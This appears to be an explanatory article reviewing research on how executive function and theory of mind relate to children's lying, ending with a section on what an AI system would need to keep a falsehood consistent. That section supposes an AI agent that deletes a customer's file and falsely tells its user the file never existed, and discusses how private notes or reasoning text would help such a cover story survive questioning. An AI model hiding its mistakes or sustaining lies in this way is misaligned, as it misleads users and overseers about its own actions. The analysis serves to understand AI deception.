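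In another experiment, Prodan and colleagues made it harder to win by repeating a successful answer. Seventy-five children aged six to eight put cartoon cards in one of two boxes and told an opponent where each card was. They wanted to keep the characters they liked and get rid of the others. One opponent always looked in the box the child named, and another always looked in the other one. The child therefore had to choose her answer like this:

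| Card | Opponent looks where she says | Opponent looks in the other box |
|---|---|---|
| One she likes | Name the wrong box | Name the right box |
| One she dislikes | Name the right box | Name the wrong box |

Children who used the more complex strategies were better at understanding second-order false beliefs, inhibitory control, flexible switching and visuospatial working memory. The link with the last three makes sense, since the right answer changed with both the card and the opponent. Second-order understanding may have helped children see why the second opponent never believed them, but they could also have learned the four combinations by trial and error. Because these abilities tend to be correlated, the results don't show which ones the children relied on.

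A useful test would change what the opponent believes before changing what he does. Suppose a child who has been winning by lying overhears the opponent say that he has noticed and won't trust her next answer. If she is thinking about his beliefs, she should tell the truth on the next turn, while a child who just repeats what works will lie again and lose.

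## How large the associations are

Studies of children's lying often disagree, partly because most are small. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it gives a better estimate of how closely lying is related to executive function and theory of mind. Two research teams each published one in 2021.

*Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. Lying had an average correlation of 0.13 with executive function (94 results) and 0.17 with theory of mind (74 results). Executive function was significantly more closely related to maintaining lies than to telling them in the first place.

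Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, looked only at theory of mind and found an average correlation of 0.23 across 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. This is higher than Sai and colleagues' figure, perhaps partly because Lee and Imuta included studies of whether children understand what a lie is. Such tests often use short stories, as belief tests do, so a child who follows stories well may do well on both.

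The link with theory of mind was strongest for lie maintenance and weakest for lies that children told without prompting. Gao and colleagues note that it was about as strong for polite lies as for selfish ones. It was also stronger for first-order than for second-order belief understanding. That comparison covers every kind of lying, including simple denials, for which first-order understanding should be enough, so second-order understanding may still help children maintain a lie.

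The results of both meta-analyses fit the activation–decision–construction model, but they also fit a simpler explanation. A child who admits to peeking may be able to say "no" but not want to. Researchers usually test how well children maintain a lie only in those who have already chosen to lie, so differences in motivation matter less and differences in ability show more clearly. This could also explain why theory of mind is least related to spontaneous lies.

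### What a correlation of 0.13 means

The fourth column of the table gives the chance that, of two children picked at random, the one with the higher test score is also the better liar, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The last column gives roughly how many children a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

| Test and meta-analysis | Correlation with lying | Share of variation | Higher scorer is the better liar | Children needed |
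|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive function (Sai and colleagues) | 0.13 | 1.7% | 54% | 460 |
| Theory of mind (Sai and colleagues) | 0.17 | 2.9% | 55% | 270 |
| Theory of mind (Lee and Imuta) | 0.23 | 5.3% | 57% | 150 |

These associations are too weak for a test of executive function to identify the liars in a classroom. Scores in the ten-round hide-and-seek game typically have a standard deviation of about four lies. With a correlation of 0.13, a child whose executive function is one standard deviation above average would tell about half a lie more than the average child over the game.

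The gap between 0.13 and 0.17 is also too small to show that theory of mind matters more than executive function. A gap that size could appear just because the theory-of-mind tests were slightly more reliable.

### How many children a study needs

To work out the sample size, statisticians first convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which the sampling error depends only on the number of children:

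z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For *r* = 0.13, z is about 0.131. The number of children needed is then

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.131)² + 3 ≈ 460.

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.05), and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of reaching it.

The papers in Sai and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged about 108 participants, and the studies in Lee and Imuta's averaged about 97. A study of 108 children has only about a 27% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.13. Studies that did detect it would overestimate it, because a correlation has to be at least 0.19 to be significant with that many children. Even Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues, who analysed the spoken statements of 319 adults, would have had only about a 64% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13.

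*Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) shows how this can make the evidence look more contradictory than it is. The researchers tested 104 Chinese children, aged about four and a half at the start, three times over eight months. The correlations between false-belief understanding and lying in the hide-and-seek game were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.17. None was significant, so anyone tallying significant results would count all three as failures to find a link. But the last two are almost exactly the average that Sai and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect an effect explaining about 13% of the variation in lying, more than twice what even Lee and Imuta's average implies.

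Wang and colleagues' results for inhibitory control are harder to reconcile with the average. They measured it with Simon Says, in which a child should obey a command only if it begins with "Simon says". Its correlations with lying in the three rounds were −0.06, −0.01 and −0.11, so children with better control lied slightly less, if anything. In the same game, Zhao and colleagues had found that children with better control lied more, with a correlation equivalent to 0.21. Chance could just about explain the difference between that and the first-round result. The Simon Says test may also have been too hard. A child who obeyed every command would score 40 out of 80, and the average score was 45, so many of the children probably showed very little inhibition.

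The shortage of children is worse in studies of lie maintenance, because these can include only children who deny peeking. If the true correlation between executive function and maintenance is 0.20, a study would need about 190 deniers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In O'Connor, Dykstra and Evans's experiment with preschoolers, just over half the children peeked and denied it. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 360 children. The quiz-card study of six- and seven-year-olds compared only 26 liars.

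### Why the true link may be stronger

Unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. If a child's score changes every time she takes a test, it can't be closely related to anything else. A test's reliability is how well it correlates with a repeat of itself, and the observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

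Wang and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much this matters. Lying scores in the first round had a correlation of 0.53 with scores four months later, and the figure for false-belief scores was 0.66. If these are the reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.17 implies a true one of

0.17 / √(0.53 × 0.66) ≈ 0.29.

Correcting for the same reliabilities would raise the correlation for executive function from 0.13 to about 0.22, or 5% of the variation. This correction is probably too large for the hide-and-seek game, because some children really changed in four months. The average number of lies rose from 4.2 to 7.0 out of 10.

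Unreliable tests of executive function are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Devine and Hughes found a moderate association between executive function and false-belief understanding, which suggests that the tests aren't mostly noise. The measures of lying are more likely to be unreliable, especially in the peeking game, where each child says "yes" or "no" once and might answer differently on another day.

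A yes-or-no measure of lying also doesn't record how close a child came to doing the opposite. Suppose children's readiness to lie follows a bell curve and has a true correlation of 0.20 with executive function. The correlation with the yes-or-no measure would be about 0.16 if half the children lie, and 0.13 if 85% do. Researchers can correct for this when they pool studies, but each study still provides less information.

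In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, 68 (85%) of the 80 children who peeked lied about it, which left 12 honest children for comparison. The researchers' model estimated that being bilingual multiplied a child's odds of lying by about 1,031. Bilingualism surely has no such effect, and the estimate is a sign that the model had too many predictors for so few honest children.

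Children may also need a minimum level of executive function to lie, beyond which having more makes little difference. If so, the correlation between lying and inhibitory control should be strongest in toddlers, some of whom haven't reached that level. The results of Evans and Lee and of Williams suggest this pattern, though the Polish study found no such link. Averaging over participants aged 2 to 19 would hide it.

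A threshold would also help explain why executive function is more closely related to maintaining a lie, since many school-age children still can't do that reliably. One limit of the tests is that, by Wang and colleagues' third round, children averaged 1.88 out of 2 on one of the first-order belief tests, which left very little variation to relate to lying.

An average across such different ages and games may therefore not mean much. Data Colada, a blog on the reliability of behavioural research, made a similar criticism of a 2019 meta-analysis of 558 studies of dishonesty, arguing that averaging results from very different tasks can produce a meaningless number. The figure of 0.13 is more useful as evidence that the association is usually weak than as an estimate for a particular age or kind of lie.

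Executive function might also make children better at lying but less inclined to do it. Children with good self-control may have less to cover up or find it easier to resist a prize. *An experimental investigation of association between children's lying and behavior problems* found that children who lied more for a reward had more behaviour problems, and the researchers suggest poor self-control as one possible reason. If, for example, the effect on ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.25 and the effect on inclination alone would produce −0.12, the observed correlation would be about 0.13.

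*The development of lying in young children* (Klafka, 2021) describes a similar difference between tasks in a study of theory of mind, which was related to lying in competitive games but not in the peeking game. The researchers suggested that what children have learned about right and wrong, and about getting into trouble, may matter more when they have broken a rule.

### Why it may be weaker

Journals are more likely to publish significant results, which can inflate the average published correlation. Suppose the true correlation with executive function is 0.10 and every study has 108 children. If journals published all the significant positive results but only 40% of the others, the published average would be about 0.13.

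Publication bias is much less likely to have produced the whole association. If the true correlation were zero, journals would have to reject more than 98% of the other results to produce an average of 0.13. Researchers in this field have published plenty of null results, including Wang and colleagues' correlations. But researchers can create the same bias within a single paper, for example by giving children four tests of executive function and reporting only the one that showed an association.

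Age could account for more of the association. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 109 children aged three to five and found that older children told more lies to help someone else win a prize. Executive function improves over the same years. If age correlated at 0.35 with lying and at 0.40 with executive function, it could produce a correlation of 0.14 between the two (0.35 × 0.40) even if executive function had no effect on lying. That is slightly more than the average correlation in the meta-analysis.

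How much age inflates the average depends on how many studies adjusted for it and how wide their age ranges were. Age can't explain every positive result, because some researchers, such as Zhao and colleagues and Evans and Lee, adjusted for it. In the peeking game, only children who peek can lie about it, and this selection problem could distort the average in either direction.

Children who speak well may do better both at lying and on the tests. To check this, Wang and colleagues had each child retell a story. The retelling scores had a correlation of at most 0.18 with false-belief understanding and 0.13 with lying. Language alone would therefore produce a correlation of at most about 0.02 (0.18 × 0.13) between the two, so it explains very little of the association in their study. But the hide-and-seek game only requires a child to indicate a cup. Language could matter much more when a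 child has to answer questions like "How did you know?", which test lie maintenance, where the reported associations are strongest.

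## Whether better executive function causes better lying

A correlation between executive function and lying doesn't show whether either one causes the other. To find out, some researchers train one ability in randomly chosen children and check whether the other changes. Others test the same children several times to see which ability improves first.

Randomly assigning children to training gives stronger evidence than testing them repeatedly, which shows only what came first and not whether it was a cause. If chance decides who gets the training, the groups should start out roughly alike in vocabulary, temperament and other traits, including ones nobody measured. A later difference in lying must then come from the training or from luck, though not necessarily from the part of the training the researchers had in mind.

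### Teaching children about mistaken beliefs

In the best-known training experiment, *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues had three-year-olds play the hide-and-seek game and kept only those who told the truth in all ten rounds. There were 42 such children, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Some of them then practised reasoning about beliefs. A child would guess that a pencil box held pencils, find out that it didn't, and say what someone who hadn't looked inside would think. The others did exercises on quantities. Both groups had six sessions, one every other day.

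The children who had learned about beliefs began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and a month later they still did so more often than the control group. Gao and colleagues mention that both groups lied more and more when they played the game on six consecutive days after the training, although the trained group still lied more often.

The training wasn't designed to improve these children's self-control. If learning about beliefs was enough to make them lie, they must already have had enough inhibitory control to point to the wrong cup. But the pencil-box exercise also requires children to hold back what they know, so it may have given them some practice at inhibition, and the experiment can't show which part of the training worked.

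Also, these children could probably lie before the training. Nautilus' *Babies Learn the Art of Deception Before Their First Birthday* describes a survey by Hoicka and colleagues in which half the parents whose children had started deceiving said their child had tried it in the past 24 hours. A three-year-old who never lies in the sticker game has probably misled someone at home. She may not have noticed that lying would work in the game, or she may have thought it was wrong, as children may have done in the permission experiments Hedrih describes. Training might change a child's ideas about the game without making her more capable of lying.

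Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on polite lies. They gave 115 nine- and ten-year-olds an unwanted present and excluded the 35 who said they liked it. Of the other 80, 66 completed the study. They had one 40-minute lesson a week for four weeks. The experimental group discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffing and jokes, while the control group discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, and again at six months, all the children took a test of how well they understood such stories and received another disappointing present. They scored one point for claiming to like the present and another for giving a plausible explanation.

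| Average score | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story understanding, trained (out of 8) | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Story understanding, control (out of 8) | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Polite lying, trained (out of 2) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lying, control (out of 2) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The trained children's understanding and lying rose and fell together, as one would expect if understanding caused the lying. Neither working memory nor inhibition predicted who lied after the lessons. At nine or ten, these children may all have had enough of both to say falsely that they liked a garbage bag. A small effect could also easily go undetected in a sample of 66.

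Over four weeks, the lessons gave children several examples of useful lies, so they may have taught more than an understanding of minds. The researchers removed a story about a white lie because it was too much like the present task, but other lies remained. In one story, a girl called Hong gets her friend Ming off a swing by saying that Ming's mother wants Ming to go home. The teacher also asked what a character could say to change what another character thought. Each group had only one student teacher, so the result may also partly reflect differences between the two teachers.

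Gao and colleagues also report that children whose story understanding improved more told more polite lies, and that this improvement explained 6.4% of the variation in lying. This adds little to the comparison between the groups. The trained children improved by about 2.6 points and the control children didn't improve, so a child's improvement mostly reflects which group she was in. Group membership alone explains about 12% of the variation.

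### Letting children discover deception

In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), Ding and colleagues followed children who were just under three at the start. The children played ten rounds of the hide-and-seek game a day for ten days, and the researchers didn't teach them to deceive. At first the children deceived the adult rarely or not at all. By the tenth day, most had worked out that they could win by lying and were doing so systematically.

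Executive function normally improves very little in ten days. Unless the game itself improved it, most of these children must have had enough to mislead the adult on the first day, but they seem to have lacked the idea of doing so.

Children with better executive function and theory of mind discovered sooner that lying works. A child who keeps losing has to remember what she said last time, connect it with the loss and stop answering honestly, which comes naturally. Executive function should help with each of these, but it would also help her learn almost any game. The result therefore shows that these abilities help a child discover that lying works, but not that they make her better at it once she knows.

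This matters for every study that tests children with the game only once. Suppose one girl would discover the trick on the second day and another on the eighth. If they played only on the first day, both would score close to zero. A week later, one would be lying in nearly every round and the other in hardly any, and soon they would be about equal again. The size of the correlation between executive function and lying would therefore depend on when the researchers tested the children.

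Another experiment from 2018 tested the reverse, whether learning to lie improves executive function. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* describes children of about three years and four months who had shown no ability to lie in a hiding game. Over four days, they hid a treat in one hand and an adult chose the hand they indicated. The researchers taught one of two groups to win by lying. The children who had learned to deceive then did better than the others on tests of executive function and theory of mind.

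If lying improves executive function, the two would be correlated even if executive function didn't help children lie. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the final tests took place the day after the training, so the improvement in belief understanding might be a brief effect of practice. The same could be true of executive function. A child who has spent four days indicating the hand that doesn't hold the treat has practised replacing an obvious answer with its opposite, which is what the day–night task requires. She may have become better at such tests without becoming more self-controlled in general.

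Kang Lee, who worked on the study, makes a broader comparison in the University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits*, saying that children who lie earlier tend to have "much better cognitive abilities". Lee is claiming a large correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the average correlation of 0.13 for executive function in Sai and colleagues' meta-analysis.

### Training executive function itself

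The most direct test would be to improve children's executive function and see whether they then lied better. No published study seems to have done this. The arrow experiment reduced how much inhibition children needed to mislead someone, but it didn't improve their ability to inhibit.

The closest evidence comes from research on outcomes other than lying. Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*, randomly assigned 235 children aged 6 to 13 to play one of two sets of computer games for eight weeks. The two sets had the same stories and pictures and differed only at a stop signal, when one group had to hold back a response and the other had to respond quickly.

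Before the training, children with better cognitive control (roughly, executive function) did better at school and on reasoning tests, were more willing to wait for a larger reward, and had fewer behaviour problems. If control caused these advantages, improving it should have increased them. The children who practised stopping improved from 56% to 62% of trials stopped successfully, while the other group went from 56% to 54%. Improvements on closely related tests lasted for a year. But the training had no detectable effect on schoolwork, reasoning, patience, mental health, creativity or the brain. For schoolwork, the results were about six times more likely if the training did nothing than if it had an effect.

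An increase of six percentage points is small, so the study doesn't show that self-control is useless. Some of the increase may also have come from caution, because the children who practised stopping became about 60 milliseconds slower to respond when there was no stop signal. Ganesan and colleagues didn't measure lying, but their results are still a warning about the research on it, because several outcomes that correlated with self-control, and looked like effects of it, didn't change when the researchers tried to change self-control.

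A similar study of lying would have to be very large. Suppose that training raised executive function by half a standard deviation, and that the whole correlation of 0.13 was causal. Lying would rise by only 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting this, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.065² ≈ 3,700 children.

If the causal effect on lie maintenance were much larger, at 0.30, each group would still need about 700 children who peeked and denied it. The training studies on theory of mind could be far smaller because their lessons had much larger effects. The children Gao and colleagues trained ended up more than two standard deviations ahead of the control group in story understanding, and nobody knows how to improve a child's executive function that much in a month.

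### Testing the same children repeatedly

When researchers can't change an ability, they can wait for it to change. They usually analyse the results with a cross-lagged model. Suppose they measure lying (L) and inhibitory control (C) in the same children twice, four months apart. They then estimate two equations:

L₂ = a·L₁ + b·C₁ + error

C₂ = c·C₁ + d·L₁ + error

Here *a* and *c* measure how far children who scored high the first time also scored high the second time. The other two, *b* and *d*, are the cross-lagged paths. Path *b* shows whether, among children who lied equally often at first, those with better control lied more four months later. Path *d* shows whether early lying predicts later control in the same way. If *b* is clearly above zero and *d* isn't, better control seems to come before more lying.

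Zhao and colleagues used this method with 97 children, whom they tested three times. They write in their abstract that inhibitory control predicted the development of lying, but the results are weaker than this suggests. Control at the second test predicted lying at the third with a path coefficient of 0.185, so a child whose control was one standard deviation better would tell about 0.6 more lies in ten rounds. The p-value was 0.063, and the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.38. Control at the first test had almost no relationship with lying at the second (a correlation of 0.02 after adjusting for age and vocabulary).

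Working memory didn't predict lying. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the game hardly requires it, because the cups are in front of the child when she answers.

Another problem is that the researchers calculated 42 correlations between lying at one testing session and an ability at another. Five were significant, and about two would be by chance alone. Their model contained five cross-lagged paths, apparently for those same five correlations. Choosing paths because their correlations were significant makes the paths seem more reliable than they are.

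Nobody had predicted the path with the lowest p-value (0.004), in which children who lied more at the second test did worse at the third on understanding how someone with a mistaken belief would feel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more honest children may have been more concerned about the experimenter's disappointment, but say the finding needs replicating. Anyone who accepts the path from inhibitory control as causal should be at least as ready to believe that lying harms children's understanding of emotions.

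The evidence is weak even for the study's clearest predictor of lying, understanding that other people want different things. At the first test, 91% of the children already understood this, so the result depends on how much the other nine or so children lied four months later.

Wang and colleagues' study of 104 slightly older children gives better evidence that theory of mind contributes to lying. It adjusted for inhibitory control, age, language and family background. Children who understood false beliefs better at one test lied more at the next, with path coefficients of 0.24 and 0.26. Each coefficient corresponds to a little over 0.8 more lies in ten rounds per standard deviation of belief understanding. Earlier lying didn't significantly predict later belief understanding.

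Wang and colleagues conclude that belief understanding leads to lying "but not vice versa". They didn't test whether the paths in the two directions differed. Their published correlations, without the adjustments, give paths of about 0.19 and 0.22 from belief understanding to lying, and about 0.06 and 0.15 from lying to belief understanding. With 104 children, these differences aren't enough to rule out an effect in both directions.

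Children's understanding of other people's beliefs predicted their lying four months later slightly better than their lying on the same day. The difference could be chance, but it also fits the ten-day study. If this understanding helps a child discover that she can win by lying, the benefit may not appear until she has played a few more times.

The children in Zhao and colleagues' study may have been too young for false-belief understanding to predict their lying. Only 10% passed the false-belief test at the start and 30% four months later, which left few children whose understanding could have affected their lying.

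*Carving Pinocchio* (Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman, 2019) tested children at about four and a half and again two years later, measuring polite lies, lies to win something and lies to cover up a misdeed. According to Wang and colleagues, neither executive function nor theory of mind was related to lying at the same age or over time.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that nearly all four-and-a-half-year-olds have the abilities they need to lie, so differences in those abilities no longer matter. This doesn't explain the theory of mind result very well, because the children Wang and colleagues tested were also about four and a half, and their belief understanding did predict lying. The two-year gap between tests may explain it better. If a child with good belief understanding starts lying a few months before her classmates, they will have caught up long before the next test. Zhao and colleagues' explanation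 still works for executive function, though, because Wang and colleagues also found no link between inhibitory control and lying at that age.

### Why coming first isn't enough

A cross-lagged path can appear even if neither ability affects the other. Suppose that some children are more mature than others in general, which makes them better at both lying and self-control. Suppose that this produces a correlation of 0.2 between the two, whether researchers measure them on the same day or four months apart. Lying scores correlate at 0.4 from one test to the next, and control scores at 0.6. The path from control to later lying is then

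b = (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.20²) ≈ 0.13.

The same calculation with 0.60 in place of 0.40 gives a path from lying to later control of about 0.08. Neither ability causes the other in this example, but both paths are above zero because a single score for lying or control is an imperfect measure of how advanced a child is. The path from control to later lying is larger only because lying scores are less stable. Researchers studying a few hundred children might find only that path significant and wrongly conclude that better control leads to better lying.

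Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the same children repeatedly and comparing each child with her own average. They can then see whether a child lies more than usual after her executive function has been better than usual. This requires at least three rounds of testing, and about a hundred children are too few for a precise estimate.

Larger samples don't help if researchers measure something other than skill at lying. *Longitudinal associations between impulsivity and lie-telling in childhood and adolescence* followed 1,148 young people, aged 9 to 15 at the start, for a year. Those who described themselves as more impulsive later reported lying more often to parents, teachers and friends, and about cheating. The study measured how often people lied, not how well, so this result doesn't contradict what Zhao and colleagues found, even though it appears to. Impulsive teenagers may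 lie for a short-term benefit without considering what happens if someone finds out. Young people who readily admit to being impulsive may also admit to more of their lies.

### A minimum, a contributor or a marker

The evidence leaves three main ways to interpret the link between executive function and lying. They differ in what they predict about age and training:

| Executive function is... | Link with lying at different ages | What training it should do |
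|---|---|---|
| A necessary minimum | Present while some children fall short, then disappears | Help only the children who fall short |
| A steady contributor | Present at every age | Help most children a little |
| A marker of general development | Disappears once researchers compare equally advanced children | Nothing |

For simple lies, the evidence best fits the idea that children need a minimum level of executive function. This would explain why the link appears in some studies of toddlers but not in the two that began at about four and a half, and how children can start lying within days once they have the idea. The minimum must be fairly low, since most of the children in the ten-day study seem to have reached it before they were three. It can't be the same for all deception, because some parents report simple tricks from babies less than a year old. Pointing to an empty cup, denying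 a misdeed and inventing an alibi probably each require a different minimum.

Executive function did not predict lying in the studies of four- to six-year-olds, as it should have if it contributed steadily to simple lies. Those studies could have missed a small effect, though, and the path that Zhao and colleagues found is about the size expected from a small contribution. The ten-day study suggests that executive function may help children learn, so that they discover how to lie sooner, but make little difference after that.

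It's harder to rule out that executive function is just a marker of general development, because no study can adjust for everything that improves between the ages of two and seven. General development could explain most of the correlations, including the faster learning in the ten-day study, but it doesn't explain the result of the arrow experiment, in which only the demands of the task changed.

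There is least evidence about lie maintenance, where a steady contribution from executive function is most plausible. More working memory would probably keep helping a child, because an adult can always ask another question. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues could test this, because the hide-and-seek game has no follow-up questions. Gao and colleagues asked children to explain what they liked about their presents, but combined the point for a plausible answer with the point for the lie itself, so their results don't show whether the lessons improved maintenance. Wang and colleagues call for longitudinal research on whether theory of mind predicts lie maintenance. That research could also measure working memory and planning, but it would need to start with enough children that a few hundred peek and deny it.

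## What an AI would need to keep a falsehood consistent

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's file by mistake and tells its user that the file never existed. If the user asks follow-up questions, the agent is in much the same position as a child who has peeked and said "no". The research on children suggests an argument about when an AI system could keep this up:

1. To keep a falsehood consistent under questioning, a speaker has to remember what it has said, keep track of what it is hiding, hold back answers that would reveal it, and work out what the listener knows and may ask next.
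2. Children do these jobs with working memory, inhibitory control, theory of mind and planning.
3. An AI system that keeps a falsehood consistent has to get the same jobs done somehow.
4. So an AI system's ability to do these jobs bears on when it can sustain a lie.

The evidence for premise 2 is patchy, especially for working memory, but the conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Even if working memory made no difference to children's lies, a liar would still have to remember what she had said, using some other ability. The research on children mainly identifies tasks that liars find difficult. It also shows the order in which children master them, but that order may not carry over to AI, because a task that is too hard for a four-year-old may be trivial for a computer.

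Premise 1 holds best for lies that need some invention and that somebody probes, but it isn't true of every falsehood. Someone who sincerely believes a wrong date can repeat it for years without lying, and so can an AI system that learned the wrong date in training. A liar can also avoid most of the work of staying consistent by refusing to elaborate. "I have no record of that file" may work as well for an AI agent as "I don't know" does for a child.

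Premise 3 is hard to deny, but only because "somehow" covers so much. This table compares what a child uses with what a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could use instead:

| Job | What a child uses | What a language model could use |
|---|---|---|
| Remember what it has said | Working memory | The text of the conversation |
| Keep track of what it hasn't said | Working memory | Working it out again each time, or private notes |
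| Hold back a revealing answer | Inhibitory control | Anything that makes the false answer a likelier output |
| Work out what the listener knows | Theory of mind | Patterns from training, applied to the conversation |
| Prepare for the next question | Planning | Text that it writes before answering |

The conclusion is about a system's ability to keep a lie consistent, not whether it would try. It is also more useful for identifying systems that would lie badly than ones that would lie well, because a serious weakness at any one of the five jobs can ruin a lie, but strength at four of them doesn't guarantee a good one.

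### Remembering what has been said

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The text it can use for each prediction, called its context window, normally includes the whole conversation. A child who said "no" has to remember saying it, whereas the model's "no" is still in its input.

Some standard memory tests are very easy for language models. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six models lists of up to 50 digits. The models repeated them almost perfectly, while adults manage about seven digits. Smaller models began to make mistakes when reversing more than 15 or 20 digits, but adults can reverse only about five. Repeating a list reveals little about a model's memory, since the digits stay in its input.

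Having the right text available doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, though. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models for proactive interference, in which old information gets in the way of newer information. The models read a long stream of entries in 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: seascape". Each category had between 3 and 400 entries, and the model had to give the latest entry for each category.

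Accuracy fell steadily each time the number of entries doubled, mostly because the models gave outdated entries. People doing similar tasks get worse at first and then level off. Larger models did better, but models with longer context windows didn't. Telling a model to forget the earlier entries raised its accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 entries per category.

The number of categories to track hurt accuracy more than the amount of text did. When Wang and Sun kept the length of the stream fixed, the model Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when it had to track two categories, but was right less than 5% of the time when it had to track all 46.

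Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested how well 39 models remembered the first and latest entries in a similar stream. With three entries per category, the models averaged about 94% on both. With 300, they gave the first entry correctly 25% of the time and the latest 3%. Every model did better on first entries, which is the reverse of what psychologists usually find in people.

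Newer models varied a lot. On a score for latest entries that runs up to about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus got 170, GPT-5 got 99 and o1, an early reasoning model, got 22. The exact scores need some caution, because GPT-5's score for first entries seems too high given its accuracy at 300 entries. But the gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and o1 is so large that this sort of interference can't be unavoidable in language models.

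These experiments didn't involve lying, but a lying agent could have the same trouble. If the agent first blames a software update and then a colleague, the old excuse stays in the conversation and may interfere with the new one. The truth may interfere too, since the agent's record of deleting the file comes before anything it told the user. A denial made early and never revised should be safer. Even so, a cover story with 20 claims is far easier to track than 46 categories with 300 entries each.

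### Keeping track of what hasn't been said

The conversation contains the agent's false claims, but not its reasons for making them or the excuse it plans to use later. To see why this matters, suppose someone asks a model to think of a number and then tries to guess it.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried this with 17 models. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked a question such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always in a new conversation.

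A person might choose 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%. She would then say "yes" to 7 in 60% of the conversations that asked about it, and "yes" to 3 in 40%. However she chooses, the proportions have to add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models answered "no" to nearly every number, including the one they had supposedly chosen. Three others had totals between 0.2 and 0.65.

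The remaining three were close to 1, but this doesn't prove that they had chosen a number. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, totalled about 1.1 for numbers up to 10, but 2.2 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. Its answers seem to have depended on how plausible "yes" would sound.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a similar account of the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object at the start, but a language model that has written nothing down has only a range of objects that fit its answers so far, and each new answer narrows the range. If the other player gives up, the model names an object that fits but that it hadn't settled on beforehand.

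Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model can't guarantee answers consistent with a secret word it has chosen if it can use only the public conversation. Suppose the model is hosting a game of hangman, the board shows "_ a _ e", and the player guesses K. The model must say "yes" if it chose "lake" and "no" if it chose "cave". But it has exactly the same information in both cases, so its chance of saying "yes" is the same, and it can't be certain of answering correctly in both.

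The proof doesn't cover a model that always chooses "lake". Such a model wouldn't need to remember anything, because it would arrive at the same word on every turn. GPT-4o came close to this in the number game. When Huang and colleagues made its output less random, the model answered "yes" to 7 about 90% of the time and hardly ever to any other number.

An AI that is lying can usually recover the truth when it needs it. If an agent's log shows that it deleted a file, it can find this out again before every answer, and it can also recall facts that it learned in training. But it can't recover an arbitrary choice that it never wrote down, such as which of three equally good excuses it was going to give.

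A model can get round the problem by writing its choice down where the user can't see it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering. But as of late 2025, chat products generally threw this text away after each turn, and Baldelli and colleagues found that ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) all failed to host hangman properly.

The researchers then tested four open models with different kinds of memory. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was this or that candidate. To pass, the model had to say "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the rest. They ran a second game in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student. The table gives the range of pass rates across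 the four models, with 50 games for each:

| What the model could use | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier reasoning text | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the length of the saved reasoning. Existing memory systems, which mostly store and retrieve what people have said, did no better at hangman than having no memory, because the secret word had never been in the conversation for them to retrieve.

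So the missing memory is easy to add, and an agent that can write to a private file already has it. Huang and colleagues regard such aids as a way round the problem rather than real working memory. They may be right, but the aids still make lies harder to catch, just as a diary of her lies would help a liar stay consistent without improving her memory.

Their results show how much writing things down can help. In a kind of magic trick, a model had to think of four numbers, shuffle and discard them according to instructions, and end up with a number that matched one it had set aside. Models that wrote no reasoning text succeeded between 0% and 26% of the time. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 97%, but o4-mini succeeded in only 36%.

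### Can a liar make it up as she goes along?

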